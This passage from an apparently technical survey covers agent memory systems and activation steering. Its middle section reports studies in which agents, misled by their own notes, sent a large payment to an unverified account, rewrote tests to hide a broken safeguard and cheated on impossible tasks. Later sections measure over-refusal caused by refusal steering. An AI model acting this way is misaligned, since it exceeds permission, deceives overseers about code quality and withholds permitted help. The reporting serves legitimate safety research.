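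Over 12 rounds of attempts, Reflexion raised the success rate in AlfWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, by 22 percentage points over strong baselines. Shinn and colleagues also report gains of 20% on HotPotQA and up to 11% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems.

A lesson in this loop only has to help with the task that produced it, and it doesn't have to last long. The version of Reflexion in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps at most three lessons and drops the oldest when it adds a fourth, so a wrong diagnosis soon disappears.

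More can go wrong when lessons persist across tasks. "Look in the kitchen first" doesn't help an agent that now has to find a towel, so the model has to separate general lessons from task-specific ones. The notes also accumulate, so the system needs a way to choose which ones to delete. A wrong lesson can affect every later task, and if nobody checks the agent's work, the error may never be detected.

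### A cheat sheet that the model rewrites

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, describe a simple system of this kind. For each new question $x_i$, a generator writes an answer $\tilde y_i$ with the current cheat sheet $M_i$ in its context. A curator then reads the old cheat sheet, the question and the answer, and writes a new cheat sheet:

$$\tilde y_i=\mathrm{Gen}(x_i,M_i),\qquad M_{i+1}=\mathrm{Cur}(M_i,x_i,\tilde y_i)$$

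The generator and the curator are the same frozen model with different prompts. Neither equation includes the correct answer, so the curator has to judge whether the generator's answer was right before it saves the method. It can also revise or remove earlier entries. A second version first retrieves the three most similar past questions and the model's answers to them. The curator then updates the cheat sheet before the generator answers.

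The most striking result came from the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles unaided and 99% with the second version. Early in the sequence, GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tries every combination, and the curator saved it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and improved only from 12% to 14%.

Other gains are not due to the notes alone. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Claude's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 50.0%, but the new prompt also contained better general instructions. With those instructions and an empty cheat sheet, it reached 36.7%, so the notes account for half of the rise, or four problems. GPT-4o scored 36.7% with both an empty cheat sheet and a cumulative one. On engineering questions, its score fell from 51.6% to 44.0% when it had notes.

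Suzgun and colleagues also tried keeping the full history of earlier problems and answers in the context. GPT-4o then got 6.7% of the AIME 2024 problems right, compared with 20.0% with a plain prompt. Some selection is clearly useful, though how useful depends on the model doing it. GPT-4o mini did worse on AIME 2024 with either version of the cheat sheet than with the plain prompt. It solved few problems correctly, so it had few good methods to save. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones should be better at choosing what to keep.

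### Why rewriting loses detail

The curator has to write out the whole cheat sheet again to change one line. Models are better at reading long texts than at reproducing them, and Suzgun and colleagues found that the curator sometimes wrote "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying an earlier section, so that section was missing from the new file.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, recorded a more drastic case. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out errands in simulated apps. After 60 updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next update cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

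Even without a sudden collapse, small losses would also add up. If each rewrite keeps a given detail with probability 0.99, the detail survives 60 rewrites with probability $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%. A program that edits only the entries that need to change avoids this because it copies the others exactly.

Zhang and colleagues built their own system, ACE, on this principle. Its notes are a list of separate entries, each with an identifier and two counters for how often the entry has helped or misled. ACE updates the list in four steps:

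1. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries were useful and which were misleading.
2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons, which it can refine over several rounds.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few new or revised entries.
4. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, appends the new entries and updates existing ones in place.

The code also compares the embeddings of entries and merges those with nearly the same meaning. It can do this after every update or only when the list no longer fits in the context. It can also filter out entries that the counters mark as harmful.

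Zhang and colleagues tested whether the incremental updates mattered by running ACE with and without them. On AppWorld's standard test set, the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3.1, completed 63.7% of the tasks without notes, 67.3% when ACE rewrote the notes in full, and 76.2% when ACE edited them entry by entry. Averaged over two test sets and two measures of success, ACE raised the score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA's optimised prompt reached 46.4.

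ACE does not always need to be given the correct answers. Without them, its AppWorld average was still 57.2, probably because running code gives reliable feedback when a call to an app either works or returns an error. Labelling terms in financial documents gives no such feedback. When ACE learned on that task as it went along, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% if the Reflector could see the correct labels, and fell to 67.3% if it could not.

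The system tolerates occasional bad lessons well. In one experiment on the same financial task, with the correct labels available, the researchers instructed the Reflector to write harmful lessons at regular intervals. When one in every five updates was harmful, accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. It fell below that of the model without notes only when every update was harmful. Long notes require more processing. On AppWorld, ACE more than doubled the input tokens per task, but most of them were the same from one call to the next. In a test with GPT-5.1, the provider's cache supplied 92% of the input tokens.

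### How behaviour changes while the model does not

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, give a formula for what these systems have in common. An agent's policy is the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. If the agent has a memory $\mathcal M$, the policy is a sum over the cases $c$ that it might retrieve:

$$\pi_{\mathcal M}(a\mid s)=\sum_{c\in\mathcal M}\rho(c\mid s)\;p_\theta(a\mid s,c)$$

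$\rho$ is the probability of retrieving case $c$ from the memory, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the frozen model takes the action after reading that case. The sum has the same form as the one for retrieved documents in the previous section, but now the agent writes the documents.

Suppose an agent files expense claims and has two stored cases. It retrieves "submit a claim" with probability 0.8, and after reading it checks the receipt 10% of the time. It retrieves "audit a claim" with probability 0.2, and then checks 90% of the time. Overall it checks the receipt with probability

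$$0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9=0.26$$

After the finance office rejects a claim, the agent adds a line about receipts to the first case. It now checks 95% of the time after reading that case, so its overall probability of checking becomes $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.9=0.94$. The function $p_\theta$ is the same, but one of its inputs has changed. Changing the retrieval probabilities would also have made checking more likely. If the agent retrieved each of the original cases half the time, it would check with probability 0.5.

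In Memento-Skills, a case is a folder of instructions and code, called a skill. A router chooses one skill for each task, the model carries out the task, and a judge compares the result with the correct answer. After a failure, the model identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites its files. If a skill's success rate stays too low, the system replaces its approach or creates a new skill. Before keeping a change, the system generates a test case, runs the revised skill on it, and restores the old version if the revised skill fails. This guards against bad changes, but the test covers only the problems the model included in it.

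Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested the system with Gemini 3.1 Flash and compared it with a version that retrieved skills but never improved them. On 65 unseen questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical research tasks, the full system scored 66.0% and the reduced one 52.3%. On 342 unseen questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers eight academic fields, the scores were 38.7% and 17.9%. On this exam, the system often reused a skill from one biology question on another. On GAIA, the agent never used most of the skills it had improved, because the test contained no similar questions. It is therefore unclear where the 14-point gain came from.

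The system also has a theoretical guarantee, which limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy:

$$\sup_s\big|V^{\pi^*}(s)-V^{\pi_{\mathcal M}}(s)\big|\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\varepsilon_{\text{LLM}}(r_{\mathcal M})+\delta_{\mathcal M}\big)$$

$V$ is the expected total reward, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The distance $r_{\mathcal M}$ measures how far a task can be from the nearest stored case, $\varepsilon_{\text{LLM}}$ is the model's error in generalising over that distance, and $\delta_{\mathcal M}$ is the retrieval error. Both errors should shrink as the library fills the space of tasks. But the guarantee is weak in practice. With $\gamma=0.9$ the fraction is $200R_{\max}$, while no two policies can differ by more than $20R_{\max}$, so the formula is informative only if the two errors sum to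 less than 0.1.

### What kind of feedback is enough

A deployed agent rarely receives a full explanation of its mistakes. More often, a customer accepts or rejects the result, or a colleague later corrects it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compared these two kinds of feedback on 97 tasks from a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated bank customers. The agent had to search about 700 policy documents to find the bank's rules. It went through the full set of tasks four times.

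The agent without a memory could search the documents but kept nothing between rounds. In the verdict condition, the agent learned after each conversation only whether the final state of the bank's database was correct. In the correction condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent then wrote its lesson as a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". If it had failed and had only the verdict, it could record what to avoid but had instructions not to guess at the right action. The researchers then froze the notes that each model had written from corrections and gave them to the other model. These are the success rates over the four rounds:

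| Model | No memory | Verdict | Correction | Other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

A single bit of feedback therefore helped, by 3.9 points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2), but corrections helped more. With corrections, Mistral solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without a memory, compared with five when it had only verdicts. Without a memory, it had solved 13 tasks, eight of them only once in four attempts, so a second run without a memory would probably have solved a few new ones too. The five could therefore be mostly luck, but 22 is too many to explain this way.

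The agent's lessons were mostly specific to individual tasks. The four rounds repeated the same 97 tasks, and the software saved a rule from a correction only if the rule included the crucial values word for word. The notes were therefore close to an answer key, although the simulated customers behaved somewhat differently each time and the agent had to recognise the situation. By the end of the first round, the store contained lessons from nearly all the other tasks, yet both models did about as well in that round as without a memory. So the experiment supports learning from feedback when situations recur, but gives little reason to expect the lessons to help with new ones.

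The transfer between models is impressive, but the same qualification applies. Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own because Sonnet had solved 62 of the tasks while learning and Mistral only 32. Even Sonnet, the stronger model, gained from Mistral's notes. However, Suzgun and colleagues got mixed results when they transferred cheat sheets between models.

The feedback in this experiment was also always correct and immediate. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once and work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

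### When the agent learns the wrong lesson

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong observe in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) that researchers typically report gains from playbooks and cheat sheets on a single benchmark. Hu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), shows why this matters. Hu studied agents that face each task only once and must carry what they learn to different tasks. This setting is harder than the banking experiment and closer to work in which actions have lasting consequences.

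Hu first tested whether ACE could improve its own way of learning by building two versions in which the part that updates the notes also keeps a memory across tasks. On AppWorld, neither version reliably beat its simpler counterpart. With a smaller model, one of them produced a much longer playbook and did worse. Hu then tried ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tasks, and found no consistent improvement over agents that kept no notes. AppWorld's tasks are related and repeatedly use the same apps, which suits a system that reuses experience.

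Hu built an automated audit to find out what an agent could have learned on Toolathlon, and applied it to 74 tasks that agents often failed. The audit found problems with the benchmark itself in all 74, but good evidence of a mistake by the agent in only 35. Because the tasks were chosen for frequent failure, these figures do not show how common faults are in the whole benchmark. In a reflection loop, an agent that fails because a test is faulty is still asked to explain what it did wrong, and may save a lesson about a mistake it did not make.

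Even a correct lesson can do harm if the agent applies it in the wrong place. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026) tested this with six frontier models (five Claude models and GPT-5.6). In every case the user's original request was reasonable, and nobody tried to manipulate the agent.

In one experiment, the agent asked the user for confirmation while doing a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. The user told it to go ahead without checking, and the agent finished the chore and wrote a note. The researchers then started a new session, loaded the note and gave the agent a high-stakes task in which looking at the details would reveal a reason to ask the user first. A judge model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. The later tasks came with instructions to be careful with irreversible actions.

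One of these notes recorded that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten attempts when it had this note, but asked about the account every time when it didn't.

Another experiment concerned software tests. Over ten sessions, the agent repaired tests that had become outdated while the code they checked was correct. It then faced 50 cases of the reverse, in which the test was right and the code had a broken safeguard. The researchers recorded how often the agent altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault. They ran each experiment with no memory, with the raw transcript of the earlier sessions, and with the agent's own notes. The figures for unsafe actions below are for everyday tasks such as appointments and payments, and those for coding tasks were similar:

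| Model | Unsafe action: no memory | Transcript | Notes | Hidden fault: no memory | Transcript | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 34% | 79% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

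GPT-5.6 hid the fault in 36% of cases without notes and 96% with them. Fable 5 was the least affected, but a safety filter ended 39% of its sessions with notes in the second experiment, and the researchers counted those sessions as not hiding the fault. In most of the altered tests, the agent had changed the expected result to match the faulty code. One of these tests required an unknown user to have permission to delete data.

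Stronger models were not always safer. ImpossibleBench is a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the test repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate on these tasks from 29% to 74%, but raised the older Sonnet 4.6's rate by only 4 points. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest of the Claude models, barely changed.

Notes about feelings had similar effects. After users described a setback caused by lenient feedback, Opus 4.7 wrote notes about being rigorous. It then claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. After users asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%.

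These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does in practice, because the researchers loaded the notes automatically and designed the later tasks so that the notes would not apply. *MemTrapBench* (2026) provides separate evidence that memory can mislead a model in this way. On tasks that tested whether a model would carry something over from an unrelated task, accuracy was 92% without memory, 94% with harmless memory and 31% with memory chosen to mislead.

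### Errors in writing and errors in applying

Liang and colleagues distinguish two points at which a lesson can become too broad. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the set of situations in which the original conversation $H$ justifies the lesson, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ the set that the wording of the note $m$ covers. The writer has made an error if the note covers situations that the conversation did not:

$$\mathrm{sc}(m)\setminus \mathrm{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset$$

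Suppose the agent acts on the note in a situation $x$ outside $\mathrm{sc}(H)$. If $x$ is in $\mathrm{sc}(m)$, the note was too broad, which is an error in writing. If $x$ is not in $\mathrm{sc}(m)$, the agent used the note beyond what it says, which is an error in applying. For example, suppose the user waived confirmation for deleting one old to-do file. The note "the user never wants to confirm" would be an error in writing. If the note instead says "the user did not want to confirm the deletion of an old to-do file" and the agent then skips a check on a payment, that is an error in applying.

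Errors in writing the notes were very common. A model rated the breadth of permission in 599 notes and in the instructions behind them, from 0 (one action on one occasion) to 4 (general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people). It rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

A transcript contains exactly what the user said and when, so any unsafe actions the agent takes with only a transcript come from misapplying the record rather than from a note worded too broadly. Sonnet 4.6 still took unsafe actions in 34% of the everyday tasks with only the transcript, compared with 79% with notes. Bad note-writing may not explain the whole difference, because a short note and a long transcript also differ in form. But better note-writing alone would not solve the problem. When the agent had to work through a batch of decisions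 that someone had already reviewed, transcripts led to about as many unsafe actions as notes did, and the researchers do not know why.

### Can people oversee notes by reading them?

Supporters of written memory often argue that people can read it and undo it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, say that because people can understand ACE's entries, experts can remove outdated or private ones. This is an advantage because a reviewer who found the note about never wanting to confirm deletions could see the danger at once and delete or rewrite it.

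Reading notes is a less reliable check when they look reasonable. In the audit by Liang and colleagues, the narrower notes, rated 2 or below, led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, and the broadest, with the maximum rating, in 86%. A reviewer who approved only the narrower notes would therefore have prevented very little harm. Only 15% of GPT-5.6's notes about permission stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but the notes still made its actions less safe.

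The wording of the notes still matters, though. When the memory file already contained a long description of the user's interests, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. The rules it still wrote were as harmful as before. A reader can therefore learn something from a note's text, but not how broadly a particular model will apply it, because that also depends on the model. To find out, someone has to run the model with and without the note on tasks where the note should not apply, and repeat the test when the model changes.

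Undoing a note's effects can also take more than deleting the note. The memory system that Tablan and colleagues used merges similar notes and writes new ones that summarise groups of old ones, so the content of a deleted note may survive in a summary. To remove it completely, an operator needs a record of which notes came from which, or a copy of the whole memory from before the note was added. Neither can reverse what the agent has already done. If the agent rewrote a test to accept a broken safeguard, the altered test stays in the code after the note is deleted.

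Liang and colleagues suggest storing each note with the task, the occasion and the person who gave the permission. This would help a reviewer, but the results with transcripts suggest that a model may ignore such limits even when it can see them. They also suggest that the surrounding software ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. This check works even if the model or the reviewer misunderstood the note, but it brings back some of the interruptions the user had asked to avoid.

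## Building a controller on hidden states

Prompts, retrieved passages and notes reach a model as text, so their effect depends on how the model processes that text. Researchers who can run the model themselves can change its hidden states directly. The simplest method adds the same vector to those states every time. A controller also sets when the change is made, how strong it is, or which layers it applies to.

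### A direction from two sets of examples

To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the frozen model on two sets of examples, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that does not. Averaging the hidden states at some layer gives a mean for each set, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. The steering vector is the difference between them, and steering adds a multiple of it to each hidden state $h$:

$$v=\mu_+-\mu_-,\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

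The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands. Two refusals give the states $(3,1)$ and $(5,3)$, with mean $(4,2)$. Two helpful answers give $(1,2)$ and $(1,0)$, with mean $(1,1)$. The steering vector towards refusal is the difference between the means, $v=(3,1)$. Suppose also that this is the last layer, that the next token can only be "Sorry" or "Sure", and that the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure" equals the first number minus the second. A harmful request produces $h=(1,2)$, so the score difference is $-1$ and the chance of "Sorry" is 27%. Adding $\alpha v$ with $\alpha=0.5$ changes the state to $(2.5,2.5)$ and raises the chance to 50%. With $\alpha=1$, the state becomes $(4,3)$ and the chance rises to 73%.

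The same vector also affects harmless requests. For one that produces $h=(0,1.5)$, the chance of "Sorry" rises from 18% without steering to 62% with $\alpha=1$. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) observed this in a small Qwen model, which declined to name two countries that use the euro when a refusal vector was added.

Researchers usually steer a real model at a middle layer. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so $\alpha v$ is still part of the sum that reaches the last layer, but it also changes what the layers in between add. That change is hard to calculate, so researchers have to test a vector's effect.

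Steering vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features, each with its own direction and few active at once. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared these feature directions with the mean difference on Gemma 2 models. Without being told to write JSON, a structured data format, the models wrote it 97.6% of the time when steered with the mean difference and 43.9% of the time with the best single feature. The features did better on mathematical reasoning. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes alternatives to adding a fixed vector. One method rotates the hidden state within a plane, and another computes a new vector from each input.

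### When one direction is enough

A mean difference can always be computed, even if the behaviour has no consistent direction. Suppose two pairs of examples for one behaviour differ by $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and two pairs for another differ by $(3,6)$ and $(3,-6)$. Both behaviours have the mean difference $(3,0)$. The cosine between each difference and the mean is 0.95 for the first behaviour and 0.45 for the second, so the mean difference describes the second behaviour badly.

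Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how reliably steering vectors work. For each of 36 behaviours, they made a steering vector from 250 examples and used a set of questions with two possible answers. They compared the scores that Llama-2-7B-chat gave the two answers with and without steering. On average, steering moved the scores in the intended direction, but it moved them the wrong way for about a third of the individual questions. This proportion ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

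Two properties of the original examples predicted which behaviours would respond well to steering. One is the average cosine just described, and the other is how well the two sets of hidden states separate when projected onto the line between their means. If the sets overlap heavily, moving a state along the line does not reliably take it from one set to the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found that properties of the training activations correlate with how well steering works. A developer can calculate the cosine and the separation before steering, although both measures come from multiple-choice questions and may be less informative about long answers.

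Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing the prompts that produce the vectors. None was clearly best, but the cosine similarities between vectors made from the same examples with different prompts ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore have similar effects on average. So a steering vector that makes a model's answers more honest, for example, may not be *the* model's representation of honesty.

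### How far to push

If $\alpha$ is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text falls apart. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens in between for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In this model, steering multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by an exponential factor and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

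$$p_\alpha(z)=\frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

$M(z)$ is the average log probability of the token in the positive examples minus that in the negative ones. Suppose the next token can be "Sorry", "However" or "Sure", with $M$ equal to 2, 1 and 0:

| Strength $\alpha$ | "Sorry" | "However" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
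| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "However" rises and then falls, even though the token is associated with refusal. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, while the tokens with the highest $M$ keep becoming more likely. The total probability of the target concept grows along an S-shaped curve. At high strengths, a few tokens have nearly all the probability, which helps explain why strong steering produces repetitive text.

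The same formula gives the cost of steering for ordinary prediction. Averaged over tokens drawn from the original distribution, the loss rises by

$$\log\sum_z p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}-\alpha\sum_z p(z)M(z)\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(M)$$

The terms proportional to $\alpha$ cancel, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the increase in loss. In a real Transformer the loss eventually levels off because the layers rescale their inputs. When $\alpha v$ is much larger than $h$, the output depends only on the direction of $v$, not on the prompt. Experiments on eleven language models mostly matched these predictions, though the curve sometimes departed from the predicted S shape when punctuation became the most likely next token.

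The theory suggests first finding the strength $\alpha$ at which the output starts to degenerate or no longer depends on the prompt. This leaves a smaller range in which to search for the strength that produces the most target behaviour without exceeding a set loss of quality. The position of each token's peak depends on the context, so no single $\alpha$ is best for every prompt.

The best strength can also change as the answer grows. Xie found that constant steering with an autoencoder feature could make a model repeat a single word, and let the strength fade with each generated token $t$ instead:

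$$\alpha_t=\frac{\alpha}{(1+\omega t)^k}$$

With $\omega=1$ and $k=3$, the strength falls to 1/8 after one token and to 1/729 after eight. This suits a task such as mathematics, where the vector only has to start the model reasoning step by step. However, the schedule is fixed in advance, regardless of what the user asks. Other methods learn a separate strength for each token.

### Deciding when to steer

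Conditional activation steering, or CAST, adds a switch. Lee and colleagues use two vectors: a behaviour vector $v$, which causes refusal, and a condition vector $c$, which helps detect the kind of request to refuse. The rule is

$$h'=h+f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h,\mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, sim is the cosine, and $f$ is 1 if the cosine passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Since the projection lies along $c$, this cosine equals the absolute value of the cosine between $h$ and $c$. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a tanh function to the projection, which changes the values somewhat.)

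In the two-number example with $c=(1,1)$ and a threshold of 0.8, the harmful request $(1,2)$ has a cosine of 0.95 with $c$, so CAST steers it and the chance of "Sorry" rises to 73%. The harmless request $(0,1.5)$ has a cosine of 0.71, so CAST doesn't steer it and the chance of "Sorry" stays at 18%.

To make the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combined each of 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of helpful answers, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. For the condition vector, they had a model write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and matched each with a harmless one from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. For both vectors, they used the direction along which the hidden states varied most instead of the difference in means. They then used a search to choose the layer to check, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it.

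For one model, Hermes 2 Pro, the search produced a rule that steers when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. The vector separates harmful from harmless prompts, but here the harmful prompts are less similar to it. An overseer who read the similarity as a harmfulness score would therefore mistake harmful prompts for harmless ones, and vice versa.

On the test prompts, the switch raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. Developers can also combine conditions, for example to refuse requests that involve either hate speech or legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one topic. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech differs more from the other categories in the test.

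### Harmless requests that look harmful

The harmless test prompts for CAST came from Alpaca, as did the harmless prompts used to build it, and most of the test prompts look nothing like harmful requests. A harder test would be to steer the model to refuse requests to build a type of weapon, then check whether it still answers a question about how that type of weapon was banned.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, built such a test. They collected 50 harmful prompts that each model had actually answered and generated 29 variations of each. Nineteen were still harmful, such as paraphrases and translations. Five kept the structure of the prompt but had a harmless purpose, and five used its harmful words in a harmless question. The researchers tested plain steering, CAST and two methods that adjust the strength to the input, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer. The table gives the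 percentage of harmful prompts refused, the percentage of harmless ones answered, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Method | Llama 8B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Plain steering | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
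| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 48.2 |

With CAST, Llama refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts, while its MMLU score fell by less than a tenth of a point. A general benchmark like MMLU cannot reveal this problem because its questions rarely resemble the requests that trigger the switch. With AlphaSteer, Gemma refused few harmless prompts but lost ten points on MMLU, so a developer has to measure both refusals of harmless prompts and performance on a general benchmark.

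The cause of over-refusal also varied between models. With CAST, Llama was more likely to refuse harmless prompts that had the same structure as a harmful one, while Gemma was more likely to refuse those that used the same words. The automatic grader missed slightly more refusals than it wrongly flagged, so the true rates of over-refusal may be a little higher than reported.

### Deciding how much and where

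CAST steers fully or not at all, at layers that a person has chosen. Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, replace the switch with a small trained network. Their method, Weighted Activation Steering, works in four steps:

1. It takes the hidden states of the last prompt token from a chosen set of the model's layers and joins them into one long vector $x$.
2. A network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units reads $x$.
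3. The network outputs an overall strength $s$ and a number for each of the model's layers. A sigmoid function turns the latter into layer weights $w_l$ between 0 and 1.
4. The system changes the hidden state at each layer $l$ by

$$\Delta h_l=s\cdot w_l\cdot\alpha\cdot d$$

Here $d$ is a fixed direction of length 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the operator sets. With $s=1$, $w_l=0.5$ and $\alpha=2$, each layer's change has length 1, and with $s=0$ nothing changes.

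Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the controller needs about 4 million parameters for each layer it reads. A controller that reads ten layers would have about 42 million parameters, around half a percent of the model's size. The controller can't compute anything until the last layer it reads has finished, and by then the model has already passed the earlier layers. To change the hidden states at those earlier layers, the system has to process the prompt a second time or start steering at the next token.

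Hegazy and colleagues computed the direction $d$ from the rows of the unembedding matrix rather than from a difference of mean activations. They averaged the rows for a set of tokens associated with refusing and subtracted the average for tokens associated with answering. At the last layer, moving along $d$ tends to raise the scores of the refusal tokens directly. The meaning of $d$ is less clear at layer 3, where the model is still far from choosing a token.

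To train the controller, Hegazy and colleagues recorded hidden states for harmful prompts from a dataset released by Anthropic and harmless ones from Alpaca. The loss rewards an $s$ close to 1 for the first set and close to 0 for the second:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{|X_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in X_{\text{harmful}}}(s(x)-1)^2+\frac{1}{|X_{\text{benign}}|}\sum_{x\in X_{\text{benign}}}s(x)^2$$

This is the loss for a probe that separates the two datasets. Training never runs the steered model, so it doesn't test whether the controller's changes lead to a refusal or spoil an answer. The two datasets may also differ in format and style, and a controller could partly rely on those differences to tell them apart.

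The table shows results for three models, each without and then with the controller. The first three rows give the percentage of harmful prompts refused, as judged by GPT-4o. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 32.0 → 93.0 | 29.0 → 91.0 | 27.0 → 95.0 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 12.2 → 78.9 | 12.0 → 78.0 | 14.0 → 81.7 |
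| AdvBench | 91.5 → 98.8 | 91.1 → 98.2 | 10.2 → 98.2 |
| MMLU | 63.0 → 60.8 | 23.0 → 22.9 | 57.1 → 54.2 |
| HellaSwag | 73.7 → 73.7 | 27.1 → 27.1 | 69.8 → 65.4 |
| Milliseconds per token | 45 → 68 | 11.7 → 15.1 | 22.1 → 35.8 |

On ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages, CAST raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals to only 46.0%. Hegazy and colleagues did limited tuning of CAST themselves, so more thorough tuning might have narrowed the gap.

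The controller's drawbacks are larger than the paper's description of "minimal" overhead suggests. Generating a token took between 29% and 62% longer. Mistral lost 4.4 points on HellaSwag and 2.9 on MMLU. The questions in both tests are harmless, so $s$ should have been close to zero, which would have left the scores almost unchanged. Llama-3.2-1B's scores did not change, but this doesn't show that the controller preserves ability, because the model was already at about the level of guessing on both four-option tests.

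How often models controlled by Weighted Activation Steering refuse harmless requests is unknown, because Hegazy and colleagues did not measure it and Canesse and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison. Hegazy and colleagues did have a judge compare answers with and without the controller on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and found no significant preference. Widespread refusals would have shown up there, but these instructions are much like the harmless training data. The results for CAST show that a method can pass such a test and still refuse many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

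The strength $\alpha$ is also a compromise. Hegazy and colleagues tried several values, settled on 2.0, and list sensitivity to this setting among the method's limitations. A change of length 1 at each of 32 layers moves the hidden state about 32 along $d$, not counting how the layers respond. The refusal grader had to label every output "refused" or "fulfilled", even nonsense, so the refusal rate alone is a poor guide to whether $\alpha$ is too high.

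### Did training set the layer weights?

Hegazy and colleagues plot the average layer weights for different kinds of harmful prompt and interpret the differences as a sign that layers specialise. For example, weights were higher in layers 3 to 8 for dangerous content and in layers 12 to 16 for privacy violations. The researchers suggest that the early layers are crucial for detecting basic safety violations.

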